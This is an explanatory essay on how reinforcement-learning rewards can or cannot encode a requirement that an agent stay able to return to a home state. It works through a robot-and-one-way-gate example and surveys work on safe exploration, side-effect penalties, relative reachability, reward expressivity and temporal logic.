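# Encoding Reachability Constraints in Reinforcement Learning Rewards

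## What it means to keep states within reach

A reachability constraint requires a system to remain able to reach some state or set of states, such as its starting point, a safe region, or the many states it could have reached before it acted. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each step. A designer who wants the agent to keep certain states within reach can build the requirement into the reward, so that losing access lowers it, or can leave the reward alone and impose the requirement as a separate rule. Building it into the reward is difficult because rewards are given for what happens, while the requirement concerns what could still happen.

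The concern has roots in three fields. Control engineers compute the sets of states from which a controller can, or cannot, keep a machine out of danger, and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) cites Mitchell and others (2005) for the basic definition. In reinforcement learning, the concern began with exploration. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that the guarantees of most exploration algorithms depended on ergodicity, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot fly again after a crash. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) then drew attention to side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the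 way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wrote that most general approaches to side effects were based on the reachability of either a starting state or a safe region.

### The model

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state therefore has to include everything that matters for the future. For a household robot, this includes its position and whether the vase is intact, which will matter when we consider returning to the starting state.

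A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The task discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of each further step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough horizon, or how far ahead outcomes count. The horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Other tasks have a fixed horizon, where the agent acts for H steps and the rewards add up without discounting.

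The value function Vπ(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

The equation has no term for reachability, so a way back raises a state's value only if the agent can collect reward by taking it.

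### A robot at a one-way gate

The running example is a robot that starts at a Dock, one step from a Hall. It can work in the Hall for a reward of 0.8 per step and return to the Dock at any time. A one-way gate leads from the Hall to a Yard, where the reward is higher but there is no route back.

| Where the robot is | Action | Where it ends up | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | Dock | 0 |
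| Dock | go to the Hall | Hall | 0 |
| Hall | work | Hall | 0.8 |
| Hall | go back | Dock | 0 |
| Hall | cross the gate | Yard | 1 |
| Yard | work | Yard | 1 |

Suppose the robot is in the Hall. Working there forever returns 0.8/(1−γ), and crossing immediately returns 1/(1−γ). When γ = 0.9, these returns are 8 and 10. Working for k steps and then crossing returns (0.8 + 0.2γᵏ)/(1−γ), which is largest at k = 0, so the robot has no reason to delay crossing.

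It does this at any γ, because crossing yields 1 rather than 0.8 on the first step and every step after, so no weighting of the steps can reverse the order. Crossing also wins over a fixed horizon of H steps, where the totals are H and 0.8H. The only exception is at the Dock, where neither action gives an immediate reward, so a robot with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer moving to waiting. At any γ above 0, it goes to the Hall and then through the gate.

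The more patient the robot is, the more it gains from crossing, so short-sightedness does not explain the behavior. The advantage of crossing is 0.2/(1−γ), which is 0.2 for the most myopic robot, 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The crossing is not a failure of learning either. Amodei and colleagues distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective, which persist even with perfect learning and infinite data, from accidents that happen while an agent is still exploring. If crossing the gate is an accident at all, it is the first kind. Whether it does harm depends on facts that the reward leaves out, such as whether somebody will want the robot back at the Dock for repairs or another job.

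### Four requirements that sound alike

"Keep the robot safe" can mean at least four things here, and a method that achieves one may not help with the others.

**Avoiding a failure set.** The designer names a set of states the agent must never enter. For a driver, these might be the states in which the car is in a river. Checking only whether the car is in the river is too late, because at some speeds and distances from the bank, no braking or steering will keep it out. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which the system ends up in the failure set whatever control one chooses. Over an unlimited time, the states outside the tube form the viability kernel, the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe for good. This set matters later for the size of penalties.

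The term "reachable" can mislead newcomers because in control theory it often describes an unsafe state. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* points out that the target set in a reachability calculation can represent either goals or unsafe states. In the paper's own tube, the disturbance (such as wind, treated as an opponent) can force the system into the target despite the controller. A system should therefore avoid states from which an unsafe set is reachable and stay in states from which home is reachable.

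In the gate example, the failure set is empty. The Yard is an absorbing state, meaning that the agent never leaves it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that work on safe reinforcement learning often deals with absorbing "fatal states", but nothing in the Yard is fatal, and it gives the highest reward on the map. A designer could turn the problem into one of avoidance by declaring the Yard a failure state, but somebody would first have to work out that no route leads back from it. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, in *When to Ask for Help*, make much the same criticism of earlier safe-learning algorithms, which assume that a safety label is available for every state the agent visits. An agent that has just pushed an object off a table may not know that the action is irreversible.

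**The agent must always be able to return to a home state**, meaning that some policy leads home from every state it visits. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift because the skier couldn't get out, even if the valley is pleasant. The states from which home is still reachable form the recoverable set, which in the gate example consists of the Dock and the Hall.

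*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies a rover that has to explore terrain without knowing in advance which places are safe. The paper's algorithm lets the rover visit a place only if the place meets a safety threshold, can be reached in one step from places already cleared, and has a path back to them that runs only through safe states. Without the last condition, the rover could end up on a safe ledge with no safe way off it.

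Whether a state is irreversible also depends on who is acting. In Xie and colleagues' table example, a human supervisor can put the fallen object back within the robot arm's reach, so the state is irreversible for the arm alone but reversible for the arm and supervisor together. They handle this by giving the agent an action that requests a reset. If the gate robot could call someone to carry it back to the Dock, the Yard would join the recoverable set and the example would no longer work.

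Requiring an agent to keep many states reachable is meant to catch losses that a requirement to return home can miss. Someone who clears out an attic can still walk back down to the living room, but can't recover the letters they threw away. The return requirement misses this loss if "home" means a place. Defining home as the exact starting state, letters included, catches the first such loss but none after it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Once the eggs are broken, the robot can't return to the starting state, so it has no incentive to avoid breaking anything else. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a penalty for losing access to the starting state is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. If the designer imposes the return requirement as a strict constraint instead, the robot can never make the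 omelette, however large the reward.

A box that blocks the agent's way illustrates the difference between keeping the starting state reachable and keeping all states reachable. Once the agent pushes the box in any direction, the agent and the box cannot both return to where they began, so checking only the starting state does not distinguish one push from another. But a box pushed into a corner is stuck, while a box pushed to the right can still be moved back, so the corner rules out far more future arrangements. The measure called relative reachability compares these losses across all states. The gate example is too small to show the difference because the robot loses access to the Dock and the Hall together. If the Hall contained a vase, a robot that smashed it and rolled back to the Dock would keep the starting location reachable but lose every state in which the vase is whole.

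Keeping states within reach can mean ensuring that a system can reach its goal. A courier who stays in the depot all day avoids every accident, can still get home and keeps most options open, but misses the five o'clock delivery. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats reaching a goal as a separate objective because guaranteeing safe operation does not guarantee that the system will achieve its goals. It defines the set of states from which, for every disturbance, some control steers the system into a goal set within the time allowed without first entering the failure set. *Back to Base* (2025) describes the same idea as a game in which the controller wins by entering the target in time without touching the failure set, while the disturbance tries to prevent this.

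A goal can also conflict with the other requirements. If somebody needs the robot in the Yard, it has to cross, and after that it can't return to the Dock.

### Being able to return, and returning

A robot meets the return requirement if it can always go back to the Dock, even if it never does. A robot that works in the Hall forever meets the requirement because it could go back at any moment. A robot that visits the Dock every evening for a month and then crosses the gate fails, despite its earlier visits, because it can no longer go back.

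Because of this difference, the obvious remedy for a robot that abandons the Dock, a bonus for being there, does not work. The designer wants the robot to work in the Hall while remaining able to return to the Dock, but no bonus of any size makes working in the Hall the best action. The robot can always cross, so the value of being in the Hall is at least 1/(1−γ). One more step of work yields 0.8 plus γ times that value, which is less than the value itself. The robot therefore crosses or, if the bonus is large enough, goes to the Dock and stays there to collect it.

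Moldovan and Abbeel use two policies to separate being able to return from actually returning. An outbound policy explores. A return policy takes over if someone recalls the agent, for instance because a helicopter is running low on fuel, and otherwise need never run. They call the outbound policy δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent home from wherever it is when recalled, with probability at least δ.

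There must be one return policy that the agent could actually use. Suppose there are two equally likely maps, and the way back goes through one state on the first map and a different state on the second. A way back exists on either map, but the agent does not know which map it is on. Moldovan and Abbeel count setting out as unsafe in that case, which is sensible because a route the agent cannot identify gives it little ability to return.

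Moldovan and Abbeel require return only with probability at least δ, which is weaker than requiring it always. For convenience, they assume that a recall is equally likely at every step. Suppose that chance is 0.1 and δ is 0.8. A robot that goes to the Hall, works for 14 steps and then crosses the gate for good is δ-safe, because there is an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) that the recall comes before the robot crosses. A robot that crosses on its second step fails, because the chance of an earlier recall is only 19 per cent. The same action in the same place is acceptable in one plan and not in the other, which is why Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies and reject definitions that only list safe states or actions. They accept a probability below 1 because there is almost always a small chance that an unlucky sequence will break the machine. Requiring certain return would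 therefore be too restrictive for most environments, and might well keep the robot at the Dock.

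## Whether a reward function can express "always able to return"

A penalty for being in the Yard can keep the robot working in the Hall, although no bonus for being at the Dock can. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every step the robot begins in the Yard. At γ = 0.9, crossing the gate now returns 1, all from the crossing itself, while working in the Hall still returns 8, so the robot stays. But this penalty depends only on where the robot is, so it is right only because the gate happens to open one way, which the designer had to know beforehand.

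Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no ordinary reward can avoid that dependence, at least if the reward has to rank policies correctly on every possible map.

### Modal tasks

Philosophers distinguish categorical facts, about what happens, from modal facts, about what could or could not happen. "Nothing travels faster than light" is categorical, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is modal and a stronger claim. An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends only on categorical facts, namely which state the agent was in and which action it took. "You should always be able to return to the start state" is a modal instruction. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it judges the agent partly by what it could have done along the way.

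They write such tasks with a modal reward R◇(s, a, τ). The extra argument τ is the transition function, the full table of probabilities p(s′ | s, a), so the reward for an action can depend on the whole map. One of their examples gives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state with no route to the initial state. A modal reward for the gate could be:

R◇(s, a, τ) = r(s, a) − 1 if no route under τ leads from s to the Dock, and r(s, a) otherwise.

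Two rewards induce the same ordering of policies if they agree, for every pair of policies, on which has the higher average return. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that, for any modal reward and any given τ, some ordinary reward induces the same ordering as the modal reward under that τ, but that no single ordinary reward does so for every τ unless the modal reward is vacuous. A modal reward is vacuous if one ordinary reward matches its ordering under every τ, so that its dependence on τ makes no real difference.

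Substituting the given τ into R◇ leaves a function of s and a alone, which proves the first half of the theorem. The second half follows from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem therefore matters only where someone can show that a particular modal reward is not vacuous, which is possible for the gate because it is small.

Take two maps with the same states and actions. On both, the robot has an extra action in the Yard, "go back", with a task reward of 0. On the first map the gate is one-way and this action leaves the robot in the Yard. On the second map the gate opens both ways and the action takes the robot to the Hall. Starting from the Hall with γ = 0.9, two simple policies have these returns:

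| Reward | Map | Work in the Hall forever | Cross, then work in the Yard forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal reward R◇ | one-way gate | 8 | 1 |
| Modal reward R◇ | two-way gate | 8 | 10 |
| Ordinary reward, Yard penalized | either | 8 | 1 |
| Ordinary reward, no penalty | either | 8 | 10 |

The modal reward reverses the ranking of the two policies when the gate changes, but no ordinary reward can. Neither policy takes an action to come back from the Yard, so each one produces the same states and actions on both maps, and an ordinary reward must give it the same return on both. Changing the size of the penalty or adding other terms in s and a doesn't help.

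Walking through a one-way gate is the worse of the two possible mistakes, because the robot cannot come back, whereas avoiding the Yard behind a two-way gate only forgoes a return of 2. A designer who is unsure about this gate should probably keep the penalty, but this advice doesn't help with gates that nobody has thought of.

The designer can get around the theorem by enlarging the state. If a sign on the gate shows whether it is one-way, and the designer includes the sign in the state, the two maps become parts of one larger map. An ordinary reward can then penalize the Yard only when the sign shows a one-way gate. Theorem 3 still holds because it compares maps over one fixed set of states. The designer still has to know what each sign implies about the way back.

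### The best policy or the whole ranking

The theorem is about orderings. An easier standard would count a reward as expressing a task if the policy the designer wants is optimal under it. Skalse and Abate show that this is nearly always possible on a given map. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action makes it the only optimal policy. For the gate, the designer gives 0 for going to the Hall, for working in the Hall and for working in the Yard, and −1 for everything else. The optimal robot goes to the Hall and works there permanently.

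The same reward has the right best policy but ranks the other policies badly. At γ = 0.9, a robot that waits at the Dock forever collects −1 on every step, for a total of −10. A robot that goes to the Hall, crosses the gate and works in the Yard makes one wrong move, for a total of −0.9. So the reward ranks permanently losing access to the Dock far above staying there safely. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard for this reason. In a complex environment, the learning algorithm will usually stop short of the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the policies it might stop at.

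Even the easier standard has limits when the designer wants to allow a whole set of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some reward only if it is defined by a list of permitted actions for each state, which the agent may mix in any proportion. On the one-way map, "never cross" defines such a set. With a reward of −1 for crossing and 0 for everything else, the optimal policies are exactly those that keep the Dock reachable.

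A reward function cannot express Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety, which requires only a sufficient probability of getting home when recalled. With the earlier numbers, the recall chance is 0.1 per step and δ = 0.8. If the robot starts at the Dock, goes to the Hall and then crosses with a 2 per cent chance on each step, the probability that the recall comes before the crossing is about 86 per cent, so the policy is δ-safe. But any reward that makes this policy optimal must make crossing an optimal action in the Hall. Crossing at once is then also optimal, even though it reduces that probability to 19 per cent, which is below δ.

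Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had found the same obstacle using a different approach in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies and a partial ordering of trajectories (finite sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments can't be expressed by any Markov reward. A Markov reward depends on the current step and not on the history. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Any Markov reward that makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some squares and up in others.

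Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward could express in nearly every condition they tested. Each task was a random set of acceptable policies, drawn 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Because the sets were arbitrary, we can't infer from this how often the tasks people care about are inexpressible.

Their other results are more encouraging for a designer who has a map of the environment. Given a finite environment and a task, an algorithm based on linear programming either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. It also extends to a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, but a task that is expressible in each environment can still have no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will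 be in. By Theorem 3, the same is true for tasks whose ideal reward changes with the map.

#### Thresholds

A designer might instead maximize the work reward subject to a constraint that some measure of keeping the Dock reachable stays above a threshold c. Skalse and Abate formalize this with two average returns, J₁ for the constrained quantity and J₂ for the task. Policies that meet the threshold are ranked by J₂ alone, and all of them rank above the policies that miss it, which are ranked by J₁ alone. The question is whether a single reward function can produce this ordering.

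Their Theorem 1 states that if any single reward reproduces an ordering built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. A weighted sum cannot reproduce the threshold ordering, because J₂ would need a positive weight above the threshold, where more J₂ is always better, and zero weight below it, where J₂ must make no difference. For example, suppose two robots cross the gate too soon, and equally soon, but one worked in the Hall beforehand while the other shuttled to the Dock and back. The threshold rule ranks them equal, but any reward that gives weight to work ranks the first robot higher. The exceptions are degenerate cases in which the two rewards already order policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it.

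This may matter less to a designer than it seems, because few people care how a reward ranks two robots that have both failed. If only the best compliant policy matters, a single reward is often enough. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem by Miller and others for the constraint "never leave this set of states". If some policy can satisfy the constraint, a modified reward has an optimal policy that obeys it and earns as much of the original reward as any obedient policy can. The theorem covers the strict return requirement when the set is the recoverable set, and finite penalties are enough.

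The theorem does not extend to a requirement that the robot actually go back. Suppose the robot must keep visiting the Dock forever. Each visit takes time from its work in the Hall, and discounting makes that loss smaller the later it comes, so the robot can always increase its discounted return by delaying the next visit by one more step. But if it delays forever, it breaks the rule. So there is no best policy, only policies that come ever closer to a discounted return of 8. Zeitler and colleagues prove that an algorithm can get within any chosen distance of the best return in polynomial time while satisfying such a requirement with probability 1. Once someone has worked out which states are recoverable, it is in this respect easier to write a reward that keeps the robot able to go back than one that makes it go back.

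### The same limit in temporal logic

Software verification researchers encountered this difference long before reinforcement learning researchers did. They state requirements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run of the system, and the system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The LTL formula "always eventually home" requires the robot to keep returning home in every run, so a robot that works in the Hall forever violates it.

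Computation tree logic (CTL) treats time as branching. Each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over paths, A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the return requirement is

AG EF home

which means that on every path, at every point, some path from there leads home. As Randour (2021) explains in *Formal Methods for System Design*, the statement needs one quantifier inside the other, and LTL has no means of nesting them.

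Laroussinie (2025), in *Emergency kit for CTL*, gives a compact proof that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home. In his first system, there is a state away from home where the system can either stay or go home for good. His second system adds another away state that it can never leave. If we record only "home" or "away" at each step, both systems have the same possible records, either away forever or away for a while and then home forever. An LTL formula depends only on those records, so it is true of both systems or of neither, whereas AG EF home is true of the first and false of the second. The argument about the two gates had the same form, with an ordinary reward in place of the LTL formula. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, makes the practical point that watching one behavior cannot show whether a system can get back to its initial state.

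Much of the work that combines reinforcement learning with temporal logic uses linear formulas, which cannot express AG EF home, the CTL formula that would be a natural objective for the agent. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for instance, develops an algorithm for LTL objectives and describes many other approaches that restrict LTL to finite runs because the full language is hard to learn.

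Recent work with branching time mostly uses PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL that replaces "on some path" with "with probability at least q". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) interprets PCTL formulas over Markov chains, and a decision process becomes a Markov chain once the agent's policy is fixed. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) does the same and constructs policies that provably satisfy certain PCTL formulas.

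Once the policy is fixed, the formula describes what the agent will do rather than what it could do. For the robot that works in the Hall forever, the Markov chain contains one path, which never leads to the Dock. "The Dock can be reached with positive probability" is therefore false in that chain, even though the robot could go back whenever it chose. To express ability, the inner "can reach" has to range over other policies, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's return policy is separate from the outbound one. Ohlmann and colleagues note that PCTL model checking often allows this, since each probabilistic operator may have its own strategy, but that their synthesis problem uses one policy throughout.

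Their method also covers only part of the "safe" fragment of PCTL, which consists of formulas whose violation shows up in finite time. That fragment excludes the "until" operator, which is used to build "eventually home". For PCTL as a whole, Ohlmann and colleagues list as an open question whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists when policies may use randomness and the full history. Switching to a branching-time logic therefore does not yet give designers a general way to train an agent that stays able to return.

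### Computing the reward from a map

The obvious reply to Theorem 3 is that its first half is enough, because the robot will work on only one map and a program can find that map's recoverable states and write the penalty. The standard procedure, which Randour sets out, starts with the home states and repeatedly adds every state that has a step into the set, until there are none left to add. On the one-way map, it starts with the Dock, adds the Hall and stops. On the two-way map, it adds the Yard in the next round. The program can then label these states "recoverable", and the requirement becomes "always stay in a recoverable state", which even LTL can express.

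The calculation takes little work compared with building the model. According to Laroussinie, the time needed to check a CTL formula is proportional to its length times the size of the model, but the model can be enormous. A house with 30 objects that may each be whole or broken has more than a billion states, before counting the robot's position.

Skalse and Abate object mainly to the knowledge this requires. They describe the construction as laborious and contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, where the designer should be able to specify a task for an unknown environment. They also say that a method requiring a model is arguably not reinforcement learning at all. That last objection is about terminology, and a designer with a good map can ignore it. The objection about unknown environments is stronger, because if the map is wrong about the gate, the penalty is wrong too, and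 the error won't show up in the robot's reward.

The alternative is to let the agent learn what is reachable while it learns the task, and Skalse and Abate sketch how in an appendix. They define an affordance as a reward function R₁ paired with its own discount factor, which together describe something the agent could do. For the return requirement, R₁ gives 1 for entering the start state, and the discount factor is very close to 1. Let V₁*(s) be the best return that the agent could get from state s if it pursued only R₁. They then replace the task reward R with

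R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V₁*(s′))

where tanh is a function that equals 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. If the agent enters a state from which it cannot reach the start, V₁* is 0 there and the agent gets nothing.

This works on both versions of the gate. If the affordance's discount factor is 0.99 and each step of waiting at the Dock counts as entering it, V₁* is 100 at the Dock and in the Hall. tanh is practically 1 there, so the reward for work in the Hall stays at 0.8. In the Yard, V₁* is 0 when the gate is one-way, which reduces the reward for crossing to 0, and 99 when the gate opens both ways, which leaves that reward intact. The designer can use the same rule for both maps without listing the recoverable states.

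To learn V₁*, the agent keeps one table of action values for the task and another for each affordance. It updates the affordance tables with an off-policy rule such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best policy for getting home while the agent does something else. The agent puts the current estimates into the formula above and learns the task from the resulting reward. Skalse and Abate expect that one could prove convergence to an optimal policy when the tables cover every state. They left implementing and testing the method to future work.

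The sketch has a serious problem in the environments it is meant for. Its convergence argument requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but a robot that has crossed a one-way gate cannot go back to explore the Hall. This is the ergodicity assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel objected to. Starting the estimates at zero helps a little, because every state then counts as a dead end until the robot has found a route home from it, but the robot will still go through the gate sooner or later as it explores. The method therefore needs a simulator, or somebody to carry the robot back during training. Skalse and Abate raise a different concern about exploration, that the agent may concentrate on states that matter for the task and learn slowly about the ones that matter for its affordances.

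The formula also requires task rewards to be positive. Designers often give a robot a negative reward for every step so that it hurries. If that reward is −1, multiplying it by zero in the Yard makes it 0, and the robot does best by crossing the gate and staying there. Subtracting a penalty instead avoids this, but the designer then has to work out how large the penalty must be. The tanh also maps most chances of return to nearly the same value. If the robot had only a 5 per cent chance of ever getting out of the Yard, V₁* there would be about 5, and tanh(5) is 0.9999, so the Yard would count as almost perfectly recoverable.

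For a single home state, the agent has to learn one more table. An agent that should keep many states reachable needs an affordance for each, so the number of tables grows with the number of those states.

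## Measuring whether a state can still be reached

Skalse and Abate's formula overrates small chances of return because V₁* keeps adding reward for as long as the robot stays at the Dock. A measure that counts only the first arrival avoids the problem. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the reachability discount γ_r is above 0 and at most 1. If the agent never reaches y, γ_r^N counts as 0. R is therefore the best return an agent can get when its only reward is a one-time reward of 1 for reaching y. R does not depend on the task reward or the task discount γ.

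A program can compute R with a recursion much like the equation for V*:

R(y; y) = 1

For x ≠ y, R(x; y) = γ_r maxₐ Σ p(z | x, a) R(z; y), where the sum is over all next states z.

On the one-way map, R(Hall; Dock) is γ_r because the robot needs one step. R(Yard; Dock) is 0, but in the other direction, R(Dock; Yard) is γ_r².

When γ_r = 1, every finite N contributes 1 and an infinite N contributes 0, so the average is the probability of arriving. R is then the highest probability of arriving under any policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that R also approaches this probability as γ_r rises towards 1. For a single policy, E[γ_r^N] is the probability of arriving times the average of γ_r^N over the runs that arrive, and that average tends to 1. The best policy may change with γ_r, but R never exceeds the highest probability of arriving, because no policy scores more than its own probability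 of arriving. R is also at least the score of the policy most likely to arrive, which tends to that highest probability.

At γ_r = 1, the recursion alone does not determine a unique answer. For the Yard, it reduces to R(Yard; Dock) = R(Yard; Dock), which is true of any number. The program has to start with every state except the target at 0 and apply the recursion repeatedly, which leaves the Yard at 0.

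### What the reachability discount changes

| Way back to the Dock | γ_r = 1 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain, in 1 step | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| certain, in 10 steps | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 39% chance in 1 step, otherwise never | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| certain, in 44 steps | 1 | 0.64 | 0.0097 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ_r = 0.9, a robot that is certain to get home in 10 steps can have the same score as one that will probably never get home, so the score alone doesn't show whether the problem is delay or risk. A robot 44 steps from home scores below 0.01 even if it is certain to get there, so a designer who treats small scores as zero would conclude that it can't get home. At γ_r = 0.99, the score doesn't fall below 0.01 until the robot is 459 steps away.

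The discount also affects which route counts as best. Suppose the robot can either take a safe 10-step path home or jump a ditch, which gets it home in one step half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. At γ_r = 0.9 the jump scores 0.45 and the path 0.35, so R is the jump's score. At γ_r = 1 the jump scores 0.5 and the path 1. A return policy that learns from the discounted score may therefore choose a risky route when a safe one is available.

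Discounting lets the penalty reflect how long a change takes to undo. At γ_r = 1, a change that takes one step to undo scores the same as one that takes a thousand. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an undiscounted penalty applies only to irreversible changes, while a discounted one also applies to reversible changes. A designer can set separate limits on delay and risk by requiring a return within H steps with probability at least δ, which Moldovan and Abbeel list as a variant of their method.

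In a large environment, the agent may never be in exactly the same state twice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a version of R that gives partial credit of e^(−d) for being at distance d from the target, so parking a centimetre from the Dock counts as nearly reaching it. The designer then has to choose how to measure distance, and with a poor measure, a cracked vase could count as nearly intact.

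### Working backwards from home

For a deterministic map, the standard procedure of starting from home and adding states round by round also yields the scores. A state added in round k has a shortest distance of k from home, so its score R is γ_r^k. One pass therefore gives the scores for every γ_r.

To always be able to return home, the robot must never leave the recoverable set, so it needs actions that keep it inside. Every state in the set other than home has such an action, because the robot can move one step closer to home without leaving the set. Home needs a separate check because it counts as reachable from itself in zero steps, even if every action there leads somewhere with no way back. The Dock passes because the robot can wait there. If every action at the Dock led to the Yard with no way back, the Dock would still belong to the set, but the robot couldn't stay in it.

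When actions have uncertain results, the program computes probabilities instead. Let P_k(s) be the best probability of getting home from s within k steps. It is 1 at home in every round, and elsewhere it starts at P₀ = 0 and follows

P_{k+1}(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) P_k(s′)

These numbers never fall from one round to the next, and they approach R when γ_r = 1. The designer picks a threshold q and keeps the states whose probability is at least q.

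For example, suppose the gate has a faulty lock that opens from the Yard side on 5 per cent of tries. If the robot can keep trying, its chance of getting out reaches 64 per cent after 20 tries and approaches certainty with more, so the Yard passes any threshold. If a failed try jams the lock for good, the chance stays at 5 per cent.

With a threshold below 1, the robot may have no way to guarantee staying in the set. Suppose that on a slope, the robot's only action takes it home with probability 0.8 and into a pit with probability 0.2. The slope meets a threshold of 0.8, but the robot leaves the set with probability 0.2. This can happen because the probability of getting home from a state is an average over the next states, and an average of 0.8 can include some zeros. It cannot happen at a threshold of 1, because an average of numbers no greater than 1 equals 1 only if all of them do.

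For lower thresholds, the program needs a second pass, which removes every state that has no action certain to stay in the set and repeats until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form a viability kernel, with the low-probability states as the failure set. On a known map, a robot that stays in the kernel also meets Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety for δ = q. A robot can meet δ-safety without staying in the kernel, because δ-safety averages over the whole plan and so permits some visits to states from which the robot cannot return.

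### When the map is uncertain

Moldovan and Abbeel deal with an agent that assigns a probability to each map it might be on. Averaging the maps into one and working backwards on that can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the gate is equally likely to open both ways or only one way. On the averaged map, "go back" works on half of all tries, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get out. Its actual chance is one half, because either every try works or none does.

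Under such beliefs, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is efficient in every case is very unlikely to exist. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a set of possible maps, one for each way of assigning true and false to the puzzle's variables. A route home exists only on the maps whose assignment solves the puzzle.

They therefore use a stricter requirement that a program can check. It keeps the averaged map but subtracts a correction whenever the agent relies on an uncertain move. For a move that either always works or never does, with probability p of working, the correction is 2p(1−p). The correction is zero when the agent is sure and largest, at 0.5, when p is one half. The program first finds the best return policy and a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the exploration policy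 that earns the most while keeping the average bound at the moment of recall at or above δ. The agent repeats both calculations after every step, as it learns more about the map.

The result is safe but cautious. For the uncertain gate, the bound on the chance of leaving the Yard is 0, although the true chance is one half. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found that the correction was twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds.

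They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The score was the reduction in entropy, which measures the rover's uncertainty about the terrain. Ordinary exploration scored 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration was impossible at δ = 1, but it scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at δ = 0.90 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. A rover that applied the 0.98 requirement to the averaged map did as poorly as one with no safety requirement.

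So the return requirement helped the rover do its task, even though it ruled out some policies. Turchetta and colleagues found something similar on a smaller patch of Mars. Without the return requirement, their rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target, while the full method explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. In both cases, getting stuck stopped the rover from exploring. The gate robot has no such reason to stay recoverable, because it earns the most reward in the Yard.

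### Learning from the agent's own steps

An agent without a map has to estimate reachability from experience. In their grid-world experiments, Krakovna and colleagues start by treating every state as unreachable from every other. When the agent steps from s to s′, the program finds every pair of states x and y with known routes from x to s and from s′ to y. The new step gives a route from x to y with a score of R(x; s) · γ_r · R(s′; y), and a shortest-path update keeps this score if it is higher than the old one. The method needs no labels or task reward, and one step through a newly found door can connect many pairs.

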